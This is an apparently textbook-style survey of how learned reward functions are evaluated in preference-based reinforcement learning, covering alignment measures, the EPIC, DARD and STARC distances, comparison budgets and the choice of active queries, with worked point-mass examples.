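$$\text{alignment} = \frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\hat w\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the true and inferred weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Multiplying all the weights in a vector by a positive number doesn't change the similarity. This suits preference comparisons because the scale of the weights can't be inferred from error-free answers.

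The squared-distance reward for the square is linear in this sense. Multiplying it out gives

$$-\lVert p-g\rVert^2 = -\lVert p\rVert^2 + 2g_xp_x + 2g_yp_y - \lVert g\rVert^2$$

The last term is a constant, so the features are $\lVert p\rVert^2$, $p_x$ and $p_y$. For the target at (−0.75, 0.8), their weights are −1, −1.5 and 1.6. An estimate of (−0.6, 0.6), which is 0.25 from the target, has an alignment of 0.99, while an estimate at the centre of the square has an alignment of 0.41.

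These alignments depend on the units of the features. If the first feature were $\lVert p\rVert^2/10$, its weight would be −10 and dominate the other two. The estimate at the centre would then have an alignment of 0.98, although it is still 1.1 from the target. So alignments are only comparable between methods that use the same features in the same units.

Sometimes there are no true weights to compare with. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use language models to invent features for tasks such as insulin dosing and highway driving, and then fit the weights to preferences. The true reward may not be a weighted sum of those features, so they check how the learned reward ranks whole runs.

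### Ranking whole runs

The measure they use is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), which comes from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A trajectory is a run of behaviour, usually a whole episode. The coefficient takes pairs of trajectories that a person has compared, works out which of each pair has the higher return under the reward function being tested, and counts how often the two verdicts agree:

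$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation from 1945, and runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It scores a reward function together with its discount factor, since discounting can change which run has the higher return (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026).

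When there are no ties, the coefficient is accuracy on a different scale, equal to twice the share of pairs answered correctly minus 1. The estimate of 0.3 on the line, with 80% accuracy, would have a coefficient of 0.6, and the worse estimate of 0.05 would have a perfect 1. Its advantages are that it ranks whole runs, which are what the policy has to optimise, and that it needs only somebody's preferences, not the true reward.

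Muslimani and colleagues intended the coefficient for people who write rewards by hand. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between candidate reward functions, with and without the coefficient. They report that participants chose functions that produced good policies 41% more often with it, and that 82% preferred having it. They also prove that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided all the runs have the same distribution of starting states.

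The choice of runs matters as much here as the choice of pairs does for accuracy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use 500 runs with the same start, taken from successive stages of training on the true reward, so that behaviour ranges from clumsy to skilled. Kharyal and colleagues use runs from training instead. In their tests, the reward models of PEBBLE scored 0.88 on a running cheetah, 0.47 on a two-legged walker and 0.35 on a humanoid that has to stand up. If there were no ties, PEBBLE's models ranked 94%, 73% and 68% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The rating-based method of Kharyal and colleagues scored higher on the walker (0.72) and the humanoid (0.63) but lower on the cheetah (0.60).

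### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that uses the size of the rewards, not just their order, but ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. Their *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) has two steps.

The first step removes shaping. It replaces the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

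where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. In words, it adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, and subtracts the discounted average over all moves. Shaping that makes it more rewarding to arrive at $s'$ also makes it less rewarding to leave, so the two effects cancel.

In a simple example, a line has only two positions, 0 and 1, and the target is at 1. Landing on 0 gives a reward of $-1$, and landing on 1 gives a reward of $0$. We shape this reward with $\Phi(0)=0$, $\Phi(1)=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

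| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | −1 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the average for leaving 0 is 1.75, the average for leaving 1 is −3.25 and the overall average is −0.75. The move from 0 to 1 therefore becomes

$$4.5 + 0.9(-3.25) - 1.75 - 0.9(-0.75) = 0.5$$

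The true reward averages −0.5 from either position, and the same move also becomes $0 - 0.45 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.5$.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 when one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, about 0.71 when the two are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. In the table, the correlation after the first step is 1, so the distance is 0. Without the first step, the correlation would have been 0.74 and the distance 0.36, even though the two rewards have the same best policy.

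If a reward depends only on position, the first step just subtracts the average (and, in some cases, multiplies by $\gamma$). We can then calculate EPIC for the five positions on the line from the distances in the earlier table. If the sampled moves land on each position equally often, the estimate of 0.3 has a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.12. The estimate of 0.05 has a correlation of 0.92 and a distance of 0.20. EPIC ranks the closer estimate, 0.3, first, whereas accuracy ranked it second, because correlation depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

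### What does a small distance guarantee?

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret. With finitely many states and actions, an agent that follows the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

of the true return, where $\lVert r\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is at least 1, and it grows when the best policies make moves that are rare in the sample. They also prove a version for continuous spaces.

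The bound is loose. No policy can lose more than the gap between the highest and lowest reward, divided by $1-\gamma$. If $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is about as large as that gap, the bound improves on this limit only when the distance is below $1/(16K)$, which is at most about 0.06. Neither estimate on the line has a distance that small. A large distance also doesn't guarantee any regret. For example, if the next state were random whatever the agent did, every policy would earn the same.

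EPIC distance predicted returns well in the maze with the wall. A reward model fitted to comparisons had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on it had returns of −5.6, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. The two adversarial models had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had returns of −27 and −31. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall and trained new policies, returns were still good with the model fitted to comparisons and still bad with the adversarial models.

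They also designed a reward to have a misleadingly small EPIC distance from the true one. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a "mirage" on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it earned −30. A random policy rarely reaches the mirage, an expert has no reason to go there, and no test of a reward model can detect errors in places it doesn't sample. With moves sampled from a random policy, the EPIC distance was therefore 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned models. Mixing random and expert moves raised it to 0.40.

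### Moves that cannot happen

EPIC's first step draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates the reward on physically impossible moves, such as a jump from the bottom right corner of the square to the top left in a single step. A formula gives a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network that has only seen short moves may output almost any value.

Wulfe and colleagues compared two learned reward models on Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. They fitted one network directly to the shaped true reward at each step and another to preference comparisons. On moves sampled from a random policy, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.165 for the comparison-based model and 0.182 for the directly fitted one, where lower is closer. Yet policies trained on the comparison-based model earned a return of 33, while those trained on the directly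 fitted model earned 82, as much as policies trained on the true reward. Over five repetitions, the gap between the two distances was only about one and a half standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that EPIC failed to distinguish two models with very different training results than that it reliably ranked them in the wrong order.

They tested the explanation by fitting a third network to shuffled data that included impossible moves. Its EPIC distance was only 0.027, so EPIC worked once the network had learned about such moves.

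Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) keeps both steps of EPIC but uses a model of how the body moves:

$$C_T(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S'') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state the body could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term can still pair two states with no direct move between them, but they will be close together. On Reacher, DARD ranked the two models correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, a gap of nearly five standard errors.

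Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as they do for a point mass whose reward is minus its distance to a target. Subtracting the local averages then leaves mostly the network's noise. On Gleave and colleagues' maze, a network fitted to the true reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. The DARD distance fell to 0.016 when the time steps were five times as long, which made neighbouring moves differ more. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret.

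*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects to the guarantees of both measures. EPIC bounds regret relative to the size of the reward, but heavy shaping can make a reward very large without changing the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. The paper argues that regret should be measured as a share of that difference, and proves that EPIC gives no bound of that kind. It also constructs an environment in which DARD assigns a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible moves.

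STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with three steps: remove everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescale, and measure the distance. One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let $V(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$. The reward then becomes

$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\big] - V(s)$$

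where $S'$ is the state that action $a$ actually leads to. If the policy is random, this is how much better it is to take action $a$ first and then act randomly than to act randomly from the start. Impossible moves play no part in it.

For any STARC distance $d$ there is a constant $U$ with the following property. If the learned reward $\hat r$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

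$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d(r,\hat r)$$

where $J$ is again the true return. There is also a constant $L$ such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least $L$ times the same product. So a small distance guarantees low regret and a large one guarantees that some change of policy that looks like an improvement would be costly. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. The constants also depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.3, say, does not translate directly into an amount of lost return.

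Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the STARC distance built the same way. Distances were harder to estimate in continuous control. On Reacher, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The order was right, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would have concluded that the shaped copy was a bad match. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase the estimated distance.

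Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, deal with samples that are missing most moves. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 combinations of starting and final cell, but an agent that steps only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD then average over too few rewards to cancel all of the shaping. The *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* adds further averages to the first step to cancel more of it, and the paper's theory concerns this robustness to missing moves. They exclude STARC from their comparison because computing $V$ can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. In one test, they tried to identify which agent a learned reward had come from, and their distance matched rewards from the same agent better than the earlier ones did.

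In their setting, the rewards of unsampled moves are unknown. A neural reward model returns a number for any move, so for the point mass the main worry is still whether those numbers can be trusted.

### Optimal behaviour from a poor match

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) gives a small example of how much reward recovery and behaviour can differ. An agent starts at the top left of an 8 by 8 grid and has to reach the bottom right. The paper's method, PRIOR, supplements the usual loss with two hints about which states matter, one from a network that predicts how a clip ends and the other from a network that predicts which clip the teacher will choose. After 40 queries to a perfect synthetic teacher, PRIOR had recovered a suitable reward and a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96 queries.

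After 40 queries, PEBBLE's reward model gave lower rewards to cells further from the goal, but its rewards were positive everywhere, which can reward an agent for staying away from the goal. Verma and Metcalf then forced all predictions to lie between −1 and 0. With this change, PRIOR and PEBBLE both produced the optimal policy, although the distance from the true reward was 0.54 for PRIOR and 0.82 for PEBBLE.

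It is unclear which distance this is. Verma and Metcalf abbreviate it to "EPC" and cite the EPIC paper, but spell it out as Episode Return Correlation Distance, which is Gleave and colleagues' name for a simpler measure that correlates the returns of whole episodes. Both measures convert correlation to distance with the same formula, so 0.54 would correspond to a correlation of 0.42 and 0.82 to one of −0.34. Under either measure, a reward somewhat negatively correlated with the true one still produced the best behaviour. On this task, the reward only had to penalise every step without penalising the goal.

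### Reporting several measures at once

Some recent work reports reward recovery as well as return. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train agents for several teachers who want different things, such as speed and low effort, and fit a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. They argue that return cannot distinguish a model that has recovered what a teacher wants from one that merely correlates with it in the states the agent visits. So they also compare each model with the true reward, using Spearman's rank correlation for single states and the TAC for whole runs. Spearman's correlation is 1 when both rewards put the states in the same order.

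A learned reward can rank every state correctly and still rank clips of behaviour incorrectly. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the target and the learned reward is minus the square root of that distance. Both rank states identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. But suppose one two-step clip has distances of 0.2 and 0.9, and another stays at 0.5 for both steps. The distances sum to 1.1 and 1.0, so the second clip has the higher true reward. The square roots sum to 1.40 and 1.41, so the first clip has the higher learned reward.

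Adikari and colleagues compared their method with two others, PbMORL and FPbRL, on a one-legged hopper, a running cheetah and a robot arm closing a drawer:

| | LEMUR | PbMORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, states | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Hopper, runs | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Cheetah, states | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Cheetah, runs | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Drawer, states | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
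| Drawer, runs | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

On the hopper, FPbRL ranks whole runs best, although it ranks states much worse than LEMUR does. Errors about single states can average out over a long run. The ranking of runs may also be a coarse test. LEMUR trains six policies, and if each contributes one run, there are 15 pairs, and a single reversal lowers the coefficient by 0.13.

The results differ again when measured by true return, with FPbRL making no progress on the hopper. However, Adikari and colleagues had kept FPbRL's original on-policy algorithm, and LEMUR also learned far more slowly on the cheetah when they gave it an on-policy algorithm. FPbRL's low return on the hopper is therefore weak evidence against its reward model.

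## How many comparisons does it take, and which ones?

Nine comparisons answered without error could identify which of 400 cells contains the point mass's target, but only if the learner already knows that the reward is a distance. Experiments with neural reward models and more complicated bodies have used between ten and ten thousand comparisons. Much of that range comes from differences in experimental set-up rather than in how hard the goals are to infer.

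### Seven hundred answers

The usual reference point is a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, which used eight simulated robotics tasks. For each task, they trained one agent on 700 comparisons judged by a person and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons judged by a synthetic teacher. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, but with more variable returns. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model may be easier to learn from, because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

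On every task but one, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. The exception was a four-legged robot, where human answers worked better. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently gave the agent a useful hint. The human results are less certain because each comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of five.

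People took three to five seconds to give a typical answer, so 700 answers take between 35 minutes and an hour. The clips lasted one to two seconds. When Christiano and colleagues replaced them with single frames, the agent learned much less from the same number of answers. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which answering time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

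### Budgets from ten to ten thousand

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten comparisons per task. The method works *offline*, learning from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without collecting new experience. It picks pairs of clips from the dataset for comparison, fits reward models to the resulting preferences, labels every recorded step with a predicted reward and trains a policy on the labelled data. On ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it reached an average normalised return of 65. The best competing method reached 57, and a method that chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement reached 30.

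Ten answers carry at most ten bits, which is far too little to specify a neural network, so the recorded behaviour must supply most of what the policy learns. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the same learning algorithm a reward of zero everywhere. Across seven tasks, the average score was 37 with the zero reward and 60 with ten answers. On a task called "push", the two scores were close, at 57.5 and 59.1. The disagreement method scored 10.6 on that task, so a reward model fitted to ten answers can be worse than no reward model.

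*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of comparisons. Its method is also offline, and its only data are the compared clips. It fits a scoring function to the preferences, then trains a policy to imitate the clips, giving more weight to those that score well. On ten Meta-World tasks, average success rose from about 51% with 50 comparisons to 78% with 500.

However, each extra comparison also supplies two more clips to imitate. Plain imitation improved from 46% to 57% over the same range, so some of the gain came from seeing more behaviour. With 50 comparisons, the full method was only about five points better than plain imitation, and some rival preference methods were worse than plain imitation.

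The result also depended on how the policy used the scores. Because a comparison doesn't show which steps decided it, Taranovic and colleagues weighted whole clips. When they weighted single steps instead, average success fell by 8 to 15 points, depending on the budget and the type of network. In a smaller test, ten people each answered 50 comparisons on two tasks, and the method again did better than the methods it was compared with.

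*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with no recorded data. Its agent learns a model of how the arm moves and uses it to predict the results of many action sequences. It picks the sequence with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty, carries out the first action and plans again. The budgets ranged from 500 comparisons for closing a door to 10,000 for a hammering task. Success averaged 76% over a million training steps, compared with 61–63% for three rival methods.

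All three papers include a task called "sweep into", in which the arm sweeps a puck into a hole:

| | Comparisons | Steps per clip | Steps shown to the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | Normalised return of 72 |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 50 | 64 | 6,400 | 35–36% success |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 500 | 64 | 64,000 | 74% success |
| Nabail and colleagues | 5,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 36% success, averaged over training |

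These results do not show that ten comparisons are better than 5,000, because Yang and colleagues' policy can draw on a stored dataset, while Nabail and colleagues' agent has to discover how to move the arm. Normalised return and success rate are different measures, and an average over training includes all the early failures. Taranovic and colleagues also vary the starting position of the hand.

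The teachers also differ. Nabail and colleagues' synthetic teacher compares true rewards. Taranovic and colleagues' teacher compares how likely an expert policy would be to take the actions in each clip, which indicates more directly what to do. The effect of the budget is therefore clear only within a single paper, and even there the amount of behaviour may change along with the number of answers.

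### Choosing the question

In active learning, the learner chooses informative questions to try to reduce the number of answers it needs. Suppose it has $M$ equally likely candidate rewards. For a pair of clips, let $p_i$ be the chance that the teacher would pick clip A if candidate $i$ were the true reward, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the $p_i$. Researchers commonly score the pair in one of three ways.

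*Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed for robots in 2017, looks for the answer that should eliminate the most candidates, whichever way it goes. For two clips, the expected amount removed is

$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

which is largest when $\bar p = \tfrac12$.

*Ensemble disagreement* treats several separately trained reward models as the candidates and measures the variance of their predictions:

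$$\frac1M\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

*Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

where $Q$ is the question, $q$ the answer, $\omega$ the unknown reward and $H$ the uncertainty in bits. For two clips and $M$ candidates, this becomes

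$$h(\bar p) - \frac1M\sum_i h(p_i)$$

with the same function $h$ as in the earlier count of bits. This is the measure that Canal and colleagues used for hidden targets: the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus what would remain if it knew the true reward.

Suppose the point mass's target is equally likely to be at (−0.75, 0.8), (−0.75, −0.8), (0.75, 0.8) or (0.75, −0.8). The mass stays still in every clip, and the teacher makes Bradley-Terry errors with $\beta = 1$.

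| Clip A | Clip B | Steps | Chance of "A", left targets | Chance of "A", right targets | Volume removed | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0) | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| (−0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| (0, 0) | (0.01, 0) | 5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the five-step question about left and right, two candidates make "A" very likely and the other two make "B" very likely. If the teacher answers "A", the two left-hand targets together have 99% of the probability. For the question about two points near the centre, both answers are about equally likely under every candidate, so either answer barely changes the probabilities. Volume removal gives both questions the highest possible score because it depends only on the average probability of each answer across the candidates,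 which is one half in both cases.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips maximizes volume removal. They think the method works in practice because the search usually gets stuck at a more useful pair before it finds an identical one. Identical clips have an information gain of zero, and choosing pairs by information gain also tends to avoid clips that people cannot tell apart.

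The table also shows that asking the same question with five-step clips gives seven times as much information as asking it with one-step clips, because differences in reward add up over the steps under the Bradley-Terry model. The advantage levels off as clips get longer, because no answer can give more than one bit.

Disagreement ranks these three questions correctly, but it can rank others differently from information gain. If one candidate gives "A" a 40% chance and the other three rule it out, the variance is 0.03, lower than for the one-step question in the table. But the information gain is higher, at 0.23 bits, because an answer of "A", though unlikely, would identify the target.

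Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. They drew 100 true rewards at random for each task and measured how closely the inferred weights aligned with the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. These rewards were weighted sums of a few known features, so there were far fewer unknowns to infer than in a neural network.

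They also derive a rule for when to stop. If each question carries a penalty in the same units as information, the learner should stop once no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. Under their assumptions, continuing past that point doesn't help, because a question's expected information can only shrink as other answers come in. With a penalty of 0.2 bits, the one-step question in the table would not be worth asking.

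Bıyık and colleagues show that when the questions come from a finite list, choosing them one at a time is guaranteed to collect at least 63% of the information that the best sequence of the same length would provide.

Learners often ask questions in batches to save computation. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) warn that the highest-scoring questions in a batch tend to be nearly identical. Once the teacher has answered one, most of the others add little. Their software library for choosing questions, *APReL*, therefore includes methods that look for questions that are both informative and different from one another.

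### Information gain for a neural network

To calculate information gain, the learner needs many candidate rewards that represent its uncertainty. These are easy to generate when the reward has three or four weights, but a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units has more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone. An ensemble provides only one candidate per network, often three or five in total, and each network has to be trained.

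Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to 200 numbers. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. It trains a network on eight initial answers and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way.
2. It uses these snapshots to find 200 directions in which the weights can vary. From then on, it considers only networks with weights $\theta = \theta_* + Az$, where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, the columns of $A$ are the directions and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers.
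3. It represents its uncertainty about $z$ with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean and a covariance matrix.
4. It draws 100 networks from this distribution, calculates the information gain of possible questions and asks the best one.
5. It updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

The update to the mean is

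$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y-\hat y)$$

where $y$ is the teacher's answer, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability and $K$ controls the size of the correction. A surprising answer moves the mean further than an expected one. The filter needs only the latest answer, whereas the methods that Zhou and Biyik compare it with go back over all the earlier ones.

The experiments used 12 continuous control tasks with recorded behaviour and 60 further questions about 50-step clips. A synthetic teacher answered roughly 5–15% of the questions incorrectly. The main measure was the log-likelihood of 3,000 test answers, which is higher when a model assigns more probability to the answers the teacher gave.

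PreferenceEKF predicted these answers better than an ensemble of five networks and ran about five times as fast. A method that samples the last layer's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo predicted them about as well as PreferenceEKF, but took 13 hours instead of 12 minutes.

### Does choosing beat chance?

Zhou and Biyik also ran every method with random questions, so we can separate the benefit of choosing questions from the benefit of a better model. The table shows how much choosing questions by information gain improved on random questions, measured by the normalised area under the curve of test log-likelihood.

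| Method | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo on the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (one network with random units switched off) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions rather than asking them at random made a large difference for the ensemble but hardly any for PreferenceEKF. With chosen questions, PreferenceEKF was 0.05 ahead of the ensemble, so even with random questions it would have been about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that chose its questions. On these tasks, learning better from each answer helped more than choosing better questions.

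Other ways of choosing questions did worse. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement or entropy, neither PreferenceEKF nor the Monte Carlo method did better than with random questions. Entropy is only the first term of information gain, $h(\bar p)$, so it has the same weakness as volume removal. With answers from many human annotators, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, perhaps because the annotators wanted different things.

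Better predictions of the answers did not lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods produced similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward.

In other papers, choosing comparisons by disagreement between reward networks has had mixed results at best. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, considered ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

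Yang and colleagues compared rules for selecting questions on seven Meta-World tasks, keeping the rest of their method unchanged. The average score was 58 with random questions and 57 with questions chosen by disagreement, which did better on three tasks and worse on four. Their own rule averaged 83, so the choice of questions can matter a lot when there are only ten.

Nabail and colleagues' rule also does better than disagreement on their harder tasks, although it makes little sense as a measure of information. It adds the average predicted chance that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of the predictions. If every reward model is certain that the first clip will win, the pair scores $1 + 0 = 1$, even though the answer is predictable. A pair gets the same score, $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, when half the models are certain that the first clip will win and half are certain that it will lose.

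Without this rule, average success across ten tasks fell from 76% to 69%. The ablation used only five repetitions, and the standard errors on some tasks were above 15 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the benefit is real, it cannot come from information about the reward alone.

### Questions about places the agent has left

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the weak results of active selection in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A question can improve the reward model overall without helping the policy, because it may concern behaviour that is no longer relevant to the policy. They call this *query-policy misalignment*.

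Suppose the point mass has learned to go to the top left corner, but two things are still uncertain. The target could be at (−0.75, 0.8) or (−0.65, 0.8), and the reward near the bottom right corner could be −2.2 or −1.6 per step. Four reward models cover all the combinations, and the mass goes to the top left under all four.

The learner would gain 0.04 bits by comparing five-step clips at (−0.8, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), on either side of the possible targets. It would gain 0.31 bits by comparing a clip in the bottom right corner with one elsewhere that every model values at −1.9 per step. A learner that selects comparisons by either disagreement or information gain would therefore choose the second. The answer would improve the reward model in that corner but would not help the mass stop in the right place.

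Hu and colleagues address this by drawing the questions from behaviour close to that of the current policy. They also change the replay buffer so that the learning algorithm trains more on this behaviour, where the reward model has recently been corrected. They report that the method needs substantially fewer human answers and substantially less simulated experience.

The rule that did so well for Yang and colleagues addresses a similar problem in a fixed dataset. They train a value function $V_i$ for each reward model and choose the pair of clips $\tau_1, \tau_2$ with the largest

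$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

If two value functions differ only by a constant, the result is zero, which is correct because a constant does not change which clip is better. If one gives the clips values of 10 and 2 and the other gives them 3 and 9, the result is 14. Values include the rewards a good policy would collect later, so a disagreement about the bottom right corner adds little to the result if the mass would leave that corner quickly under both models.

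Questions about distant places can still be valuable. If one reward model gave the bottom right corner a higher reward than the top left, a policy trained on it would go to the bottom right. A learner that queries only the current policy's behaviour could miss such an error until the policy changes. Nabail and colleagues instead send the agent to places where its models are uncertain, so that the teacher can judge what happens there. This requires more simulated experience, but it can correct a mistaken reward that questions about familiar behaviour would miss.

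## What can an agent learn before it sees any comparison?

Simulated practice costs computer time, while answers cost a person's time, so it makes sense to do as much learning as possible before the first question. Practice alone cannot tell the agent where the target is. It can teach the agent how its body moves, which places it can reach and how to get to them, and the answers then have less left to determine. (Comparisons about earlier goals are another source of practice, but someone has to answer them.)

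### Exploring before the first question

Clips of an untrained agent jittering near its starting point give a teacher little to judge. PEBBLE, the 2021 system of Lee and colleagues, therefore starts with a phase in which the agent earns reward for variety. The aim is to raise the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s)\big]$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. Entropy is highest when the visits spread evenly over the available states. For a body with many joints it is impractical to estimate $p$ directly, so PEBBLE uses distances instead. In a region with many visits, each visited state has close neighbours, and in a region with few, the neighbours are far away. The reward in this phase is

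$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the replay buffer. The program also divides this reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

Suppose the point mass has spent its first episode near the centre of the square. The $k$-th nearest neighbour of a state there might be 0.02 away, which gives a reward of −3.9. In an empty part of the square, the distance might be 0.4 and the reward −0.9, so the agent learns to go there. As it collects more states there, the reward falls and the agent does better by moving on. When the questions begin, the buffer has clips from several parts of the square, and an answer about two of them can rule out a large area where the goal might have been.

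The exploration phase lasted only 10,000 steps, about ten episodes. Lee and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot that had to learn to walk from 1,400 answers. The agent learned faster and ended up walking better with exploration. They argue that this is because more varied clips lead to a better reward model. But exploration also produces a policy that can already move and a buffer of useful transitions, either of which could help even if the questions were no better.

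Lee and colleagues also added the same exploration phase to an on-policy version of the 2017 method, and it improved results on the four-legged robot and the two-legged walker. That version cannot reuse old transitions, so reuse of the buffer explains at most part of the benefit. However, the agent started from the policy learned during exploration, so the result does not isolate the effect of the questions. Isolating it would require showing a teacher clips from the exploration phase and training a fresh agent on the answers.

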